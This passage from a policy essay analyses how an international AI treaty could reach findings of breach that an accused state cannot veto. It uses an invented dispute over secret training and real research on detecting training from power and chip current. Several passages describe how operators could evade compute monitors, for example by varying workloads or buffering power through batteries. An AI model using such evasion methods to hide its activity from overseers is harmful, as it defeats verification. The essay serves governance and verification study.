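Pressure can also shift back to the voting governments when the proposer is determined to act. In 2024 the Commission proposed duties on subsidised electric cars from China, under a procedure similar to the one for anti-dumping duties. China opened investigations into European brandy, pork and dairy products, which gave several governments a reason to vote against the duties. On 4 October ten member states voted in favour, five voted against and twelve abstained. The opponents fell far short of the qualified majority needed to block the duties, so the Commission imposed them. The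 proposal would have failed if it had needed a qualified majority in favour.

Whether a party starts the process seems to depend largely on what it stands to gain. WTO complainants want to recover lost exports, and they have brought hundreds of cases. The E3 considered Iran's programme a threat to their own security, but even they waited until their power to start the process was about to expire. A state considering a challenge inspection would bear most of the burden while sharing the benefit with every other member, and the Commission had little to gain from fining Spain. However, a party with a strong interest of its own is easier to accuse of bias, and Iran made that accusation against the E3.

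One way to relieve the pressure is to require somebody to act, without discretion. South Korea had to put the sanctions draft before the Council in September 2025, whatever it thought of the E3's case. It did so, abstained in the vote and called for more diplomacy. The Commission also had to make a recommendation about Spain within a fixed time, but it could choose the amount, so the governments that wanted leniency could still try to persuade it.

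## Could an accused AI state still block a finding under either rule?

Under consensus minus one, an accused state could block a finding by getting one other member to object. Under negative consensus, it would be very unlikely to win the vote, but it might keep the report from reaching a vote, for instance by shutting out inspectors or leaving the panel without members. No treaty yet limits the development of advanced AI, so the treaty, the states and the dispute below are invented, but the research on detecting secret training is real.

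### Counting votes in a treaty of 20

Suppose the treaty has 20 members and one accuses another of a breach, which leaves 18 uninvolved.

| Rule | Votes that stop the finding | Allies the accused state needs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Consensus | 1 | None |
| Consensus minus one | 1, not counting the accused state's own | 1 |
| Rejection by three-quarters | 15 | 14 |
| Negative consensus | 20 | 19, including the accuser |

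A finding stands unless three-quarters of the members vote to reject it. This rule is like the one for challenge inspections, except that it lets both disputing states vote. If neither could, the accused state would need the votes of 15 of the 18 uninvolved members to block the finding.

Under negative consensus, an accused state would do better to use threats or a side deal to make the accuser drop the case before the panel reports than to seek 19 allies to block the finding. The treaty could let any other member take over an abandoned complaint, but that would make it harder for the two governments to settle.

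### How likely is a shielding state?

A simple model illustrates how fragile consensus minus one is. Suppose that each of the m uninvolved members shields the accused state with probability p, independently of the others. The finding passes only if none of them does, which has probability (1 − p)^m. The table gives this probability for this invented treaty and for a body the size of the OSCE, which would have 55 uninvolved members.

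| Chance that any one member shields | Finding passes, 18 uninvolved | Finding passes, 55 uninvolved |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 83% | 58% |
| 5% | 40% | 6% |
| 10% | 15% | 0.3% |

If each of 18 governments is 95% likely not to block a finding, the finding will still fail more often than not. Each new member makes a finding less likely, which is a problem for an AI treaty that needs wide membership to stop companies from moving their training abroad.

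The assumption of independence is unrealistic because governments have allies, watch one another and depend on the same suppliers. This affects the result in two opposite ways.

Dependence makes some members much more likely to shield the accused state. If one of the 18 is a firm ally with a 90% chance of objecting, and the others stay at 5%, the chance that the finding passes falls from 40% to 4%. Suppose instead that six members rent most of their computing from the accused state's companies, or run their public services on its models, and that each has a 30% chance of objecting. The finding then passes about 6% of the time.

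But dependent governments also tend to decide together, which makes the finding more likely to pass. One objection is enough to block it, so the accused state gains nothing from any others. If those six always act as a bloc, with a 30% chance that the bloc objects, the finding passes 38% of the time.

For a leading AI state, the first effect would probably matter more. The state could threaten to cut off chips or access to its best models, and it would need to frighten only one government. An equally powerful accuser could press its own clients not to object, but it would have to succeed with every member. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) describes how few companies make the essential parts of an AI chip. ASML builds all the machines that print the most advanced circuits, and three firms make the high-bandwidth memory. These companies' home governments could resist pressure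 better because they have something to bargain with, but most of the 20 members would not.

Clustering has the opposite effect on a rule that lets three-quarters of members reject a finding. If each of the 18 uninvolved members voted by a separate coin toss, the accused state would get the 14 allies it needs only about 1.5% of the time. If all 18 followed the same toss, it would get them half the time. A state with a few scattered friends is therefore unlikely to block a finding under that rule, but a state on which most of the membership depends may be able to. Under negative consensus, even that state could not block the finding as long as the accuser continued to support it.

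### Norland shuts the door

In the invented case, Esteria accuses Norland of breaking a ban on training runs larger than 10^26 operations (single calculations). Koopmanschap and Barten found published proposals for limits ranging from 10^24 to 10^27. Norland has a data centre with 50,000 chips comparable to Nvidia's H100, which it has declared as a site for inference, or running finished models for customers. Esteria says the site has spent ten weeks training a new model. If each chip managed 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, the training run would have used about 1.2 × 10^26 operations, which is above the limit.

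Esteria files its complaint on day 1. The treaty uses negative consensus to open cases as well as to adopt reports, so Norland cannot stop the case by voting.

On day 2, inspectors ask to enter the site and to see its power readings and job records. Norland refuses, saying that the site also does military work. Neither voting rule can make Norland let the inspectors in. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) notes that Russia stopped allowing inspections under its nuclear arms treaty with the United States in 2023. The commission overseeing that treaty decides by consensus.

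The drafters could make refusing inspection a breach in its own right, as Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. They add that a verifier could presume an uncooperative state guilty of the underlying violation, as in nuclear non-proliferation. The panel would then only have to establish that Norland kept the inspectors out, which Norland could hardly deny. This would hurt honest states with real secrets, and a rival could use accusations as an easy way to see inside their facilities.

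Strict limits on what inspectors may see would reduce that drawback. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) calls the aim "filterability", meaning that monitoring should separate proof of compliance from everything else, and the inspected state should be able to check what the monitors collected and kept. Daley considers it conjecture that anyone could achieve this for AI computing against a hostile government. Even routine figures on chip use might reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, and a rival could store the figures until it can analyze them better.

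The inspectors could also ask Norland to switch the site off while they investigate, a step Baker and colleagues would reserve for extreme cases. A pause would keep Norland from finishing the model while its lawyers argued. If Norland were innocent, the pause would also waste $2.4 million of computing a day, at the rental price of $2 per chip per hour that Baker and colleagues use in a cost estimate.

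By day 5 the case needs a panel of three experts, and Norland rejects every name. If the members had to agree on appointments, Norland could keep the panel empty, much as the United States emptied the Appellate Body. The treaty could prevent this with a roster of 15 experts, chosen before any dispute arises. After three days without agreement, the head of the secretariat would draw three names from the roster by lot. Roster members would serve until someone replaced them.

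Governments would lose some control over who judged them, and the roster's expertise could become outdated. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) estimates that AI capabilities change on cycles of six to 24 months, whereas chemical weapons inspectors still largely use protocols from 1997. Qualified people are also expensive. International inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at the leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. Many of the best candidates would have worked for a company that the treaty regulates.

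Norland stops paying its contributions on day 8. Suppose the treaty employs 100 inspectors at $500,000 each, and Norland normally covers 30% of the $50 million payroll. A reserve of $30 million, collected in advance, would replace Norland's share for two years. The budget should also roll over automatically, adjusted for inflation, so that Norland could not veto the next one as Russia did in the OSCE. These sums are small for governments that regulate an industry of this size. But an automatic budget takes away their usual way to discipline a wasteful secretariat.

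### What could the panel know?

Norland says that it used the chips only for inference. The hardware would not show whether this is true, because most chips that can run AI models can also train them (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, *Summary*, 2026).

The site's electricity use might reveal AI training. In a large training run, thousands of chips calculate together and then exchange results roughly once a second, so the site's power use rises and falls in a steady rhythm. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) built a detector that follows this rhythm as it drifts. When the operator did not try to hide training, the detector caught at least 96% of runs in five minutes, with a 1% false-alarm rate. The best disguise varied the amount of work between exchanges and hid training in up to 73% of five-minute periods, but the detector still caught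 87% of the disguised runs over a full day. In a small experiment, this disguise also required 93% more computing to train an equally good model.

These results come from simulated power data because the researchers had no measurements from a real multi-chip site. Norland could also offer several credible explanations for an alarm. Bulk testing of a finished model can produce a similar rhythm, as can some non-AI calculations. Batteries between the chips and the meter could flatten the signal, and data centres have ordinary reasons to install them, because large swings in demand cause problems for the grid. Inspectors could put a second meter between the batteries and the chips, but only if Norland let them in.

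A sensor closer to the chip gives a clearer signal. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a coil around a chip's power supply and taught a detector to recognise permitted work. The detector caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. At that rate, sensors on all 50,000 of Norland's chips would raise more than 5,000 false alarms an hour, so a working system would have to combine their readings before alerting a panel. If Norland trained a model while the detector was learning to recognise permitted work, the detector could miss later training without any sign of a fault. Inspectors would therefore need to supervise the learning period.

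Both methods are better at detecting training than at measuring how much took place, and Esteria has to prove the amount. Esteria's figure of 1.2 × 10^26 is based on 4 × 10^14 useful operations per chip per second. If Norland's engineers managed only 3 × 10^14, the same ten weeks would come to 0.9 × 10^26, which is legal. Baker and colleagues discuss estimating a site's computing from its power use and comparing the total with what the operator has declared. Assuming very efficient chips would make cheating harder, but the estimate might then include computing that never happened, which honest operators would be unable to account for.

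The treaty could avoid much of this argument by also requiring states to declare any training run above 10^24 operations. Norland's site could pass that mark in about 14 hours, so ten weeks of undeclared training would be an obvious breach at any plausible efficiency. However, many more companies and universities would have to report ordinary research.

Job records could give the panel firmer numbers. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a device that records a digital fingerprint of everything entering and leaving a data centre. The operator keeps the original data, and a separate, trusted cluster can later rerun the work and check that it matches. Norland would have to keep the data for as long as it wanted to be able to show compliance. Baker and colleagues estimate that storing usage data adds about 0.01% to the cost of running a large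 model, so a claim that storage was too expensive would not be very convincing.

Norland might also defend itself with cryptographic proofs. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes proofs that a given reply came from a model the provider had committed to in advance. Enough of these proofs could show that customers' requests accounted for most of the site's capacity, but they would not show what the remaining chips were doing.

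Even careful accounting of computing leaves significant gaps. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, argue that strong auditing could limit the error in companies' reports of their computing to about 6%, even if the companies tried to cheat. At a company with a million chips, that error could hide the work of 60,000 chips, enough to exceed 10^26 operations in about seven weeks.

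The panel would have far less evidence if Norland had used an undeclared site. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can find most data centres with more than about 10,000 H100-class chips by their cooling equipment, but they cannot rule out that a government could deliberately hide one with 10,000 to 100,000 chips. At Esteria's assumed speed, 100,000 chips would reach the limit in 29 days, and 10,000 in less than ten months. Evidence of such a site would probably come from spies, intercepted messages or a whistleblower.

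Very little of this equipment is ready for use. According to Oxford Martin School's *Verification for International AI Governance*, states could verify rules on AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. In *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A*, a survey by a self-described non-expert, David (in Somerville) (2026) says that a treaty to pause training signed today would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites. That would make the panel's job easier, since it would need little interpretation to judge a site that was drawing 50 megawatts when it should be off.

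Whistleblower programmes and staff interviews could start soonest. A large AI project usually involves hundreds of employees, and Baker and colleagues suggest having relevant staff regularly visit an office the inspectors control, so that nobody can tell who has talked. They are unsure how well this would work against a government that picked loyal staff and told each of them very little.

### Secrets, appeals and the exit

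Esteria has an intercepted message in which a Norland official discusses the training run. On day 15, Esteria offers to show the message to the panel but not to Norland. Norland replies that it cannot answer evidence it cannot see. This complaint is fair, and it is more serious than Russia's demand for "neutral evidence" in the *Palmer* case, because Russia had the photographs.

Daley proposes a security-cleared or jointly trusted panel for sensitive tests of monitoring technology. The panel would protect the methods but publish its conclusions and the range of uncertainty. The treaty could use the same kind of panel for disputes. A cleared lawyer could challenge the intercept on Norland's behalf without showing it to Norland, and the panel could refuse to base a finding on secret evidence alone. That refusal is the most important safeguard, because a government can forge or misread an intercept.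 But it would also let some guilty states escape a finding, especially those with hidden sites, where secret intelligence may be the only evidence.

Norland pleads national security on day 25, saying that the work served its armed forces and that no foreign panel may review it. If the treaty had a security exception that each state could interpret for itself, the case would end here. The drafters could instead let a security plea limit what the panel publishes or what penalty follows, but not stop the panel from ruling. Governments with large military AI programmes would dislike this, and some might refuse to sign. More of them would sign if the treaty exempted military sites, but they could then move any forbidden run to a military site.

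The panel reports on day 45 that Norland broke the limit, and Norland appeals. Under the invented treaty, five other members of the roster then have 21 days to decide the appeal, and if they miss the deadline, the panel's report goes forward unchanged. Norland therefore has nothing to gain from delay. If an appeal instead suspended adoption for as long as it lasted, the problem of the appeal into the void would recur. But the deadline also means a hurried review for hard cases, and an overworked appeal panel could let a bad report through by running out of time.

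On day 60 Norland announces that it is leaving the treaty. The treaty requires a year's notice and keeps the panel's authority over anything a state did before its departure, so the case continues. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires only three months' notice, which would give other governments little time to respond to a state preparing a ten-week training run. A longer period makes joining riskier, because governments do not know what AI will be able to do a year from now. It also binds Norland only legally, since nobody can force Norland to keep cooperating once it has decided to leave.

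The report takes effect on day 75. The treaty does not require a meeting, because Norland and its friends might stay away to prevent a quorum. To block the report, they would have to persuade all 20 members, including Esteria, to reject it in writing, but only four do.

The finding is on record, but Norland finished its model weeks ago. Daley warns that a system that detects a forbidden run only after the model is trained and copied provides "information, not a warning". Seventy-five days would be remarkably fast by WTO standards, but it is still longer than the training run. Only inspections or a pause in the first few days could have stopped the training, and both depend more on Norland's cooperation than on any vote.

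### When the automatic finding is wrong

Norland may have been innocent. The panel may have misjudged a steady rhythm in power use that came from bulk testing and an intercepted official who was only boasting. Negative consensus would adopt this mistaken report just as reliably as a correct one, and it would adopt a mistaken acquittal automatically too. A wrong finding against Norland could do more harm than a bad trade ruling, because other states might punish Norland, or decide that the treaty had failed and start forbidden runs of their own.

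Such mistakes are quite likely if monitors treat an alarm as proof. Suppose they watch 1,000 large data centres, one of which is being used for secret training, with a detector that performs as well as the one Kimpson and colleagues simulated. It has an 87% chance of flagging that site and, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, will also flag about one of the other 999. An alarm is then correct slightly less than half the time.

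A second, independent kind of evidence makes a finding of guilt much more reliable. If an examination of job records would implicate 80% of guilty sites and 5% of innocent ones, a site that failed both tests would be guilty about 93% of the time. Baker and colleagues recommend several largely independent methods of verification so that one can compensate for the weaknesses of another. But a power meter and a current sensor might not be independent, because the same bulk testing could look like training on both.

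The treaty should therefore say how sure the panel has to be. A single alarm could justify questions or an inspection, while a finding could require two independent kinds of evidence and a high probability of guilt. Andersson Sundén and colleagues want unusual computing activity to trigger inspections automatically, because states have been reluctant to accuse a violator with a powerful patron. That seems sensible for inspections, but if an alarm also led straight to a finding, and the finding were adopted automatically, a state could be condemned because of one faulty sensor.

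Requiring the experts to be unanimous can also protect an innocent state. Suppose that each of three panellists reaches the right answer 90% of the time, independently. A majority of them would wrongly condemn an innocent state in 2.8% of cases and catch a guilty one in 97%. If a finding required all three, they would wrongly condemn an innocent state in 0.1% of cases, but would catch a guilty one in only 73%. In practice, the difference between majority and unanimity would be smaller, because panellists who read the same evidence tend to make the same mistakes.

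Calculation cannot determine which error is worse. Daley recalls that in early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year under a proposed ban on nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. Each number reflected how much doubt a government was willing to accept, and neither came from the seismologists. Governments would have to make a similar choice about AI, and they should make it before a dispute, when none of them knows whether it will be the accuser or the accused.

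An appeal would help only if it covered the facts. The WTO limited its Appellate Body to questions of law, which made some sense when both sides agreed on basic facts, such as what a tariff was. In Norland's case, the most likely mistakes concern batteries, chip efficiency and bulk testing. The appeal panel would need its own engineers and permission to consider new evidence, and it would have only 21 days to do this work.

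Letting three-quarters of the members reject a report would give Norland a last defence that Esteria could not veto, and it would work against glaring errors. If each of the 18 uninvolved governments had a 90% chance of recognising the mistake and voting to reject the report, Norland would get the 14 allies it needed 97% of the time. If the chance were 70%, which seems more realistic for a dispute about power readings, it would get them only a third of the time. Guilty states could use the same procedure, and one that supplied chips or models to most of the members might well succeed.

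A strict standard of proof therefore offers the best protection, followed by an appeal on the facts. The rejection vote is worth adding only if the members are reasonably independent of the states they are likely to judge. The treaty could also let Norland reopen the case whenever it produced new job records or cryptographic proofs. The finding would stand in the meantime, so Norland could not use this to delay it. To reopen the case, however, Norland would have to reveal information it had chosen to keep secret on day 2.

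## Would the leading AI states accept a rule they could not block?

The United States and China, which lead in advanced AI, would mostly determine whether a country like Norland ever faced an automatic finding. Neither has agreed to automatic findings. No international AI agreement in force in December 2026 appears to include a procedure for finding a government in breach, and the most detailed draft of one would give both countries a veto.

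### What exists in late 2026

The Council of Europe has written the first binding international treaty on AI and human rights. It will take effect about three months after five signatories ratify it, including three Council of Europe members, according to BABL AI's *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures*. The treaty had 21 signatories in June (Council of Europe, 2026), but the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* lists only one ratification, by the European Union in May. The United States signed in September 2024 but has not ratified, and China has not signed.

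Even if the convention were in force, it would not settle a case like Norland's. It does not limit training, and it asks its Conference of the Parties to help governments settle disputes amicably, not to rule on them. The Conference cannot adopt a voting procedure until the convention takes effect. Governments can also choose how to deal with private companies, which train most of the advanced models. Norway has promised to apply the convention's principles to them, while Ukraine has promised only "other appropriate measures".

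The United Nations has two new bodies that discuss AI, but neither has the job of investigating or judging governments. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI consists of 40 experts serving in a personal capacity, who published their first report on 1 July 2026, according to UN News (2026). They presented it a few days later in Geneva at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which the UN (2026) describes as a place to discuss cooperation and "share best practices". Delegations from 163 countries attended. The meeting produced a co-chairs' summary of themes and areas of convergence, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* (2026). The panel shows that governments will let independent experts publish on AI.

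The EU's AI Act comes closer to a rule that no government can block. If a member state fails to apply the Act, the European Commission can take that state to the EU's Court of Justice, and the state cannot veto the judgment. But EU governments accepted the court's authority decades ago for EU law in general, and the court has no authority over the United States or China.

### What Washington and Beijing have said

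In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI. This leaves room for a deal between governments, but little for an independent panel that could rule against the United States.

China sounds friendlier to international institutions, and its premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025. But supporting a cooperation body commits China to much less than letting foreign experts inspect its data centres would. China's insistence on a high threshold for inspections under the nuclear test ban treaty is probably a better guide to how it would negotiate.

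The United States and China are at least talking about AI. At a September 2026 summit in Washington, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and scheduled talks on AI for November (Wu, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*). The White House called the talks a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Xi said that AI must develop under human control, while Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that it could threaten humanity (*China, US to open AI 'comm channel'*, 2026). Trump intended to leave the regulation of advanced AI "exactly where it is" (Mills, 2026, *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement*).

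Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November and agreed to keep humans involved in major military decisions that use AI. Neither side has explained how this would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

An incident channel could still help in a dispute, because one government could ask the other about a suspicious data centre before making a public accusation. But the government that asked would have to rely on whatever answer it got.

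### Two draft treaties

Researchers have gone much further than governments. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would ban the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. A later draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group, has the same aim (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*).

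| | Draft published with the book | Scher and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who decides on a breach | A council of 15: the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected states | A council of two, the United States and China, which may add members |
| Vote for a finding | Majority | Consensus |
| Vote for a challenge inspection | Majority | Consensus |
| Whether an accused council member votes | Not stated | Not stated |
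| Allies the United States or China would need to block a finding against itself | Seven, if all 15 vote | None |

Neither draft requires an accused council member to recuse itself, so it would presumably vote. Under the later draft, the United States could block an inspection of its own data centre and any finding against it. It could also shield a third country. The council also needs consensus to appoint the head of the technical body and adopt the budget, so either government could block the appointment, as happened when the Appellate Body lost its members, or the budget, as happened when the OSCE ran short of money.

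Scher and colleagues explain that the council reflects the balance of power, since no AI agreement would work without both countries. They also want the council to be small enough to change the rules quickly. These are good reasons to give the two governments control over the treaty's technical limits, but much weaker reasons to let each government decide whether it has broken those limits.

Majority voting would not guarantee an inspection either. In both drafts, the inspected state and the state that asked for the inspection must each approve the inspectors. The treaty's staff would keep lists of approved inspectors, but a government that lost the vote could still keep the team out by approving nobody.

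The later draft is considerably stronger on declared training. It forbids any run above 10^24 operations and requires written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. A disagreement between the two governments therefore stops a declared run from starting, but it also prevents any finding about a suspected secret run. The draft tries to bring most computing under the stricter rules for declared training by banning groups of more than 16 H100-class chips outside monitored sites.

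It also lets a member act alone. A government with "credible evidence" that someone is trying to build superintelligence may take "Protective Actions", which range from cyber sabotage to military strikes on AI hardware. These are a last resort, and the council reviews afterwards whether they were necessary and proportionate. But a finding against the attacker needs consensus like any other, so if the United States bombed a Chinese data centre over a mistaken suspicion, it could veto a finding that it had acted wrongly.

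### Why they might accept

The rule would appeal to each government mainly because its rival would lose the veto too. Suppose a government intends to obey the treaty and sees a 20% chance that its rival will cheat. It expects a panel to catch a cheating state 70% of the time and wrongly condemn an honest one 3% of the time. If it values a finding against its rival at 10 points and one against itself at −30, giving up both vetoes brings an expected gain of 1.4 points (0.2 × 0.7 × 10) and an expected loss of 0.9 (0.03 × 30), so it should accept.

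Suppose the same government sees a 20% chance that it will want to cheat too. Its expected loss rises to 4.9 points, and it should refuse. The numbers are invented, but they suggest that a government's answer depends heavily on whether it wants to keep the option of breaking the treaty. Its rival could reasonably treat a refusal as a warning sign but not as proof, because a government with legitimate military secrets might also refuse.

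A finding would be valuable mainly because it could persuade other countries. American and Chinese intelligence agencies may already know what the other side is doing, but a third country can easily dismiss an accusation from a rival. It would find a neutral panel's conclusion harder to ignore when deciding whether to keep selling chip-making equipment to the accused state. Finke (2026) argues in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that if members cannot physically stop one another's training, the main reason to comply is the damage a violation would do to their reputation. A veto reduces that damage by keeping the accusation in dispute.

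Fear of unilateral action could also make a panel attractive, as American trade threats did during the Uruguay Round. A government would rather answer a panel's questions than lose a data centre to an air strike. But many of the governments that the United States threatened in the 1980s were much weaker than the United States. The United States and China both have nuclear weapons, and each may trust deterrence more than a panel.

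Great powers have already accepted military inspections that they could not block alone. The United States, Russia and China all belong to the Chemical Weapons Convention, which provides for challenge inspections. Although the United States gave up its veto over these inspections at the OPCW, a 1998 American law lets the president refuse one that may threaten national security.

### Why they might refuse

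In a council of only the two leading states, both rules from the 1990s could let the accuser decide alone. Under consensus minus one, if China accused the United States, only China's vote would count. If negative consensus applied directly to the accusation, China could secure adoption by supporting its own case. Negative consensus would be fair only if independent experts wrote the report.

Neither government would let its rival rule that it had broken the treaty, so they would need to keep the veto or bring in outsiders. Neutral outsiders would be hard to find, because many countries depend on one of the two for defence, trade or computing. The same dependence would influence votes in an enlarged council.

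A wrong ruling would also be harder to repair than one in trade. A government can regain lost market access, but it may never recover lost time in AI. Finke puts the American lead over China at about seven months, and the invented case against Norland took 75 days, more than a third of that. If the United States had to stop training for that long and turned out to be innocent, an apology would not restore its position. China might worry more about a slow panel, because American cheating could make the lead too large to close before the panel ruled.

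Finke expects governments to care less about sovereignty if they come to see AI as a danger comparable to nuclear war, and cites as evidence the inspections that members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty accepted. But the treaty does not require its five recognised nuclear powers to open their weapons programmes to those inspections. When the United States and Russia limited their own arsenals, they inspected each other and settled disputes in a commission where each had a veto. A government alarmed about AI could also decide that it must build superintelligence before its rival does.

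### Staying out and leaving

A government that disliked the rule could stay out. MIRI argues that an agreement could work without every country, because a coalition that controlled advanced chips, the factories that make them and access to cloud computing could deter or detect outsiders. That is plausible if the outsider has to import its chips, but much less so if it is the United States or China.

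Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. A pause by both the United States and China would last longer, but without enforcement elsewhere, the next competitor would probably catch up within a couple of years. The two governments could therefore agree on a rule for themselves first, but they would soon need other countries to accept it.

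A member could also leave the treaty. The United States withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, saying that it hindered defences against terrorists and rogue states. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, which many members still do not recognise. For an AI treaty, Finke suggests a notice period of four months, roughly the shortest time in which anyone has yet built a leading AI data centre. This would let members respond if a country outside the treaty began building one.

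Scher and colleagues prefer 12 months, during which a departing state would have to hand over or disable its large groups of AI chips. A great power that had decided to race would hardly do so voluntarily. Scher and colleagues also mention kill switches that would let the United States and China permanently shut down each other's chips, though their draft does not require them. A government that accepted such a switch would be giving up far more than a veto over findings.

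An easy exit makes it safer to join a treaty without a veto, but it also lets an accused state leave instead of accepting the finding. How much this matters depends on what the state would lose by leaving. If only members could buy advanced chips, a state that imported them would be reluctant to leave over one finding, but a state that made its own would have much less to lose.

### Accepting part of the rule

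The United States and China might accept automatic publication more readily than automatic penalties. Independent experts would publish their conclusion by a fixed date, and it would become the official finding under the treaty without a vote. Members would decide separately on any penalty, and the two governments could keep their vetoes at that stage. The OSCE's Moscow Mechanism already produces reports that an accused state cannot stop, although the OSCE has not adopted them.

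Publication would still worry an accused state. If the treaty allowed members to act alone on "credible evidence", a published finding would be the best evidence a rival could have. The accused state could veto collective sanctions, but that would not stop a rival from attacking its data centres. The two governments would therefore probably accept automatic findings only if the treaty also banned the use of force without the council's approval. That ban would be hard to justify to anyone who thought superintelligence could kill everybody, since a guilty state could veto the use of force against a forbidden project. Economic sanctions could partly make up for this, because each government could impose its own without a vote.

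Members could also begin with automatic findings on minor breaches that are easy to check and unlikely to start a war, such as a missing declaration, a disabled camera or a refusal to admit inspectors. This would fit an early stage of the agreement that Scher and colleagues propose. They would build up to the full agreement in stages, starting with transparency and confidence-building, because they see no political will for the rest yet. Governments could see how the experts treated them before giving up the veto over an accusation of secret training. Trade negotiators also moved in steps, but they took six years to get from a right to a panel in 1989 to automatic adoption of reports in 1995, and AI could change a great deal in that time.

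The members could also give up the veto for a three-year trial and then decide whether to continue. Finke recommends something similar for a whole agreement on AI limits, with a five-year term and an optional two-year extension. But companies that expected the limits to end could spend the last months preparing to expand. A state planning to cheat could likewise wait for the veto to return.

The voting rule for renewal would matter more than the length of the trial. If renewal required consensus, a state under investigation could block it and regain its veto before the finding. If the rule continued unless a majority voted to end it, no state could regain its veto alone, but a government that regretted joining would have to leave the treaty to escape the rule. A workable compromise might let each state take back its veto after the trial with six months' notice, except in cases already open.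 The other members could use those months to inspect that state's data centres while it still had no veto.
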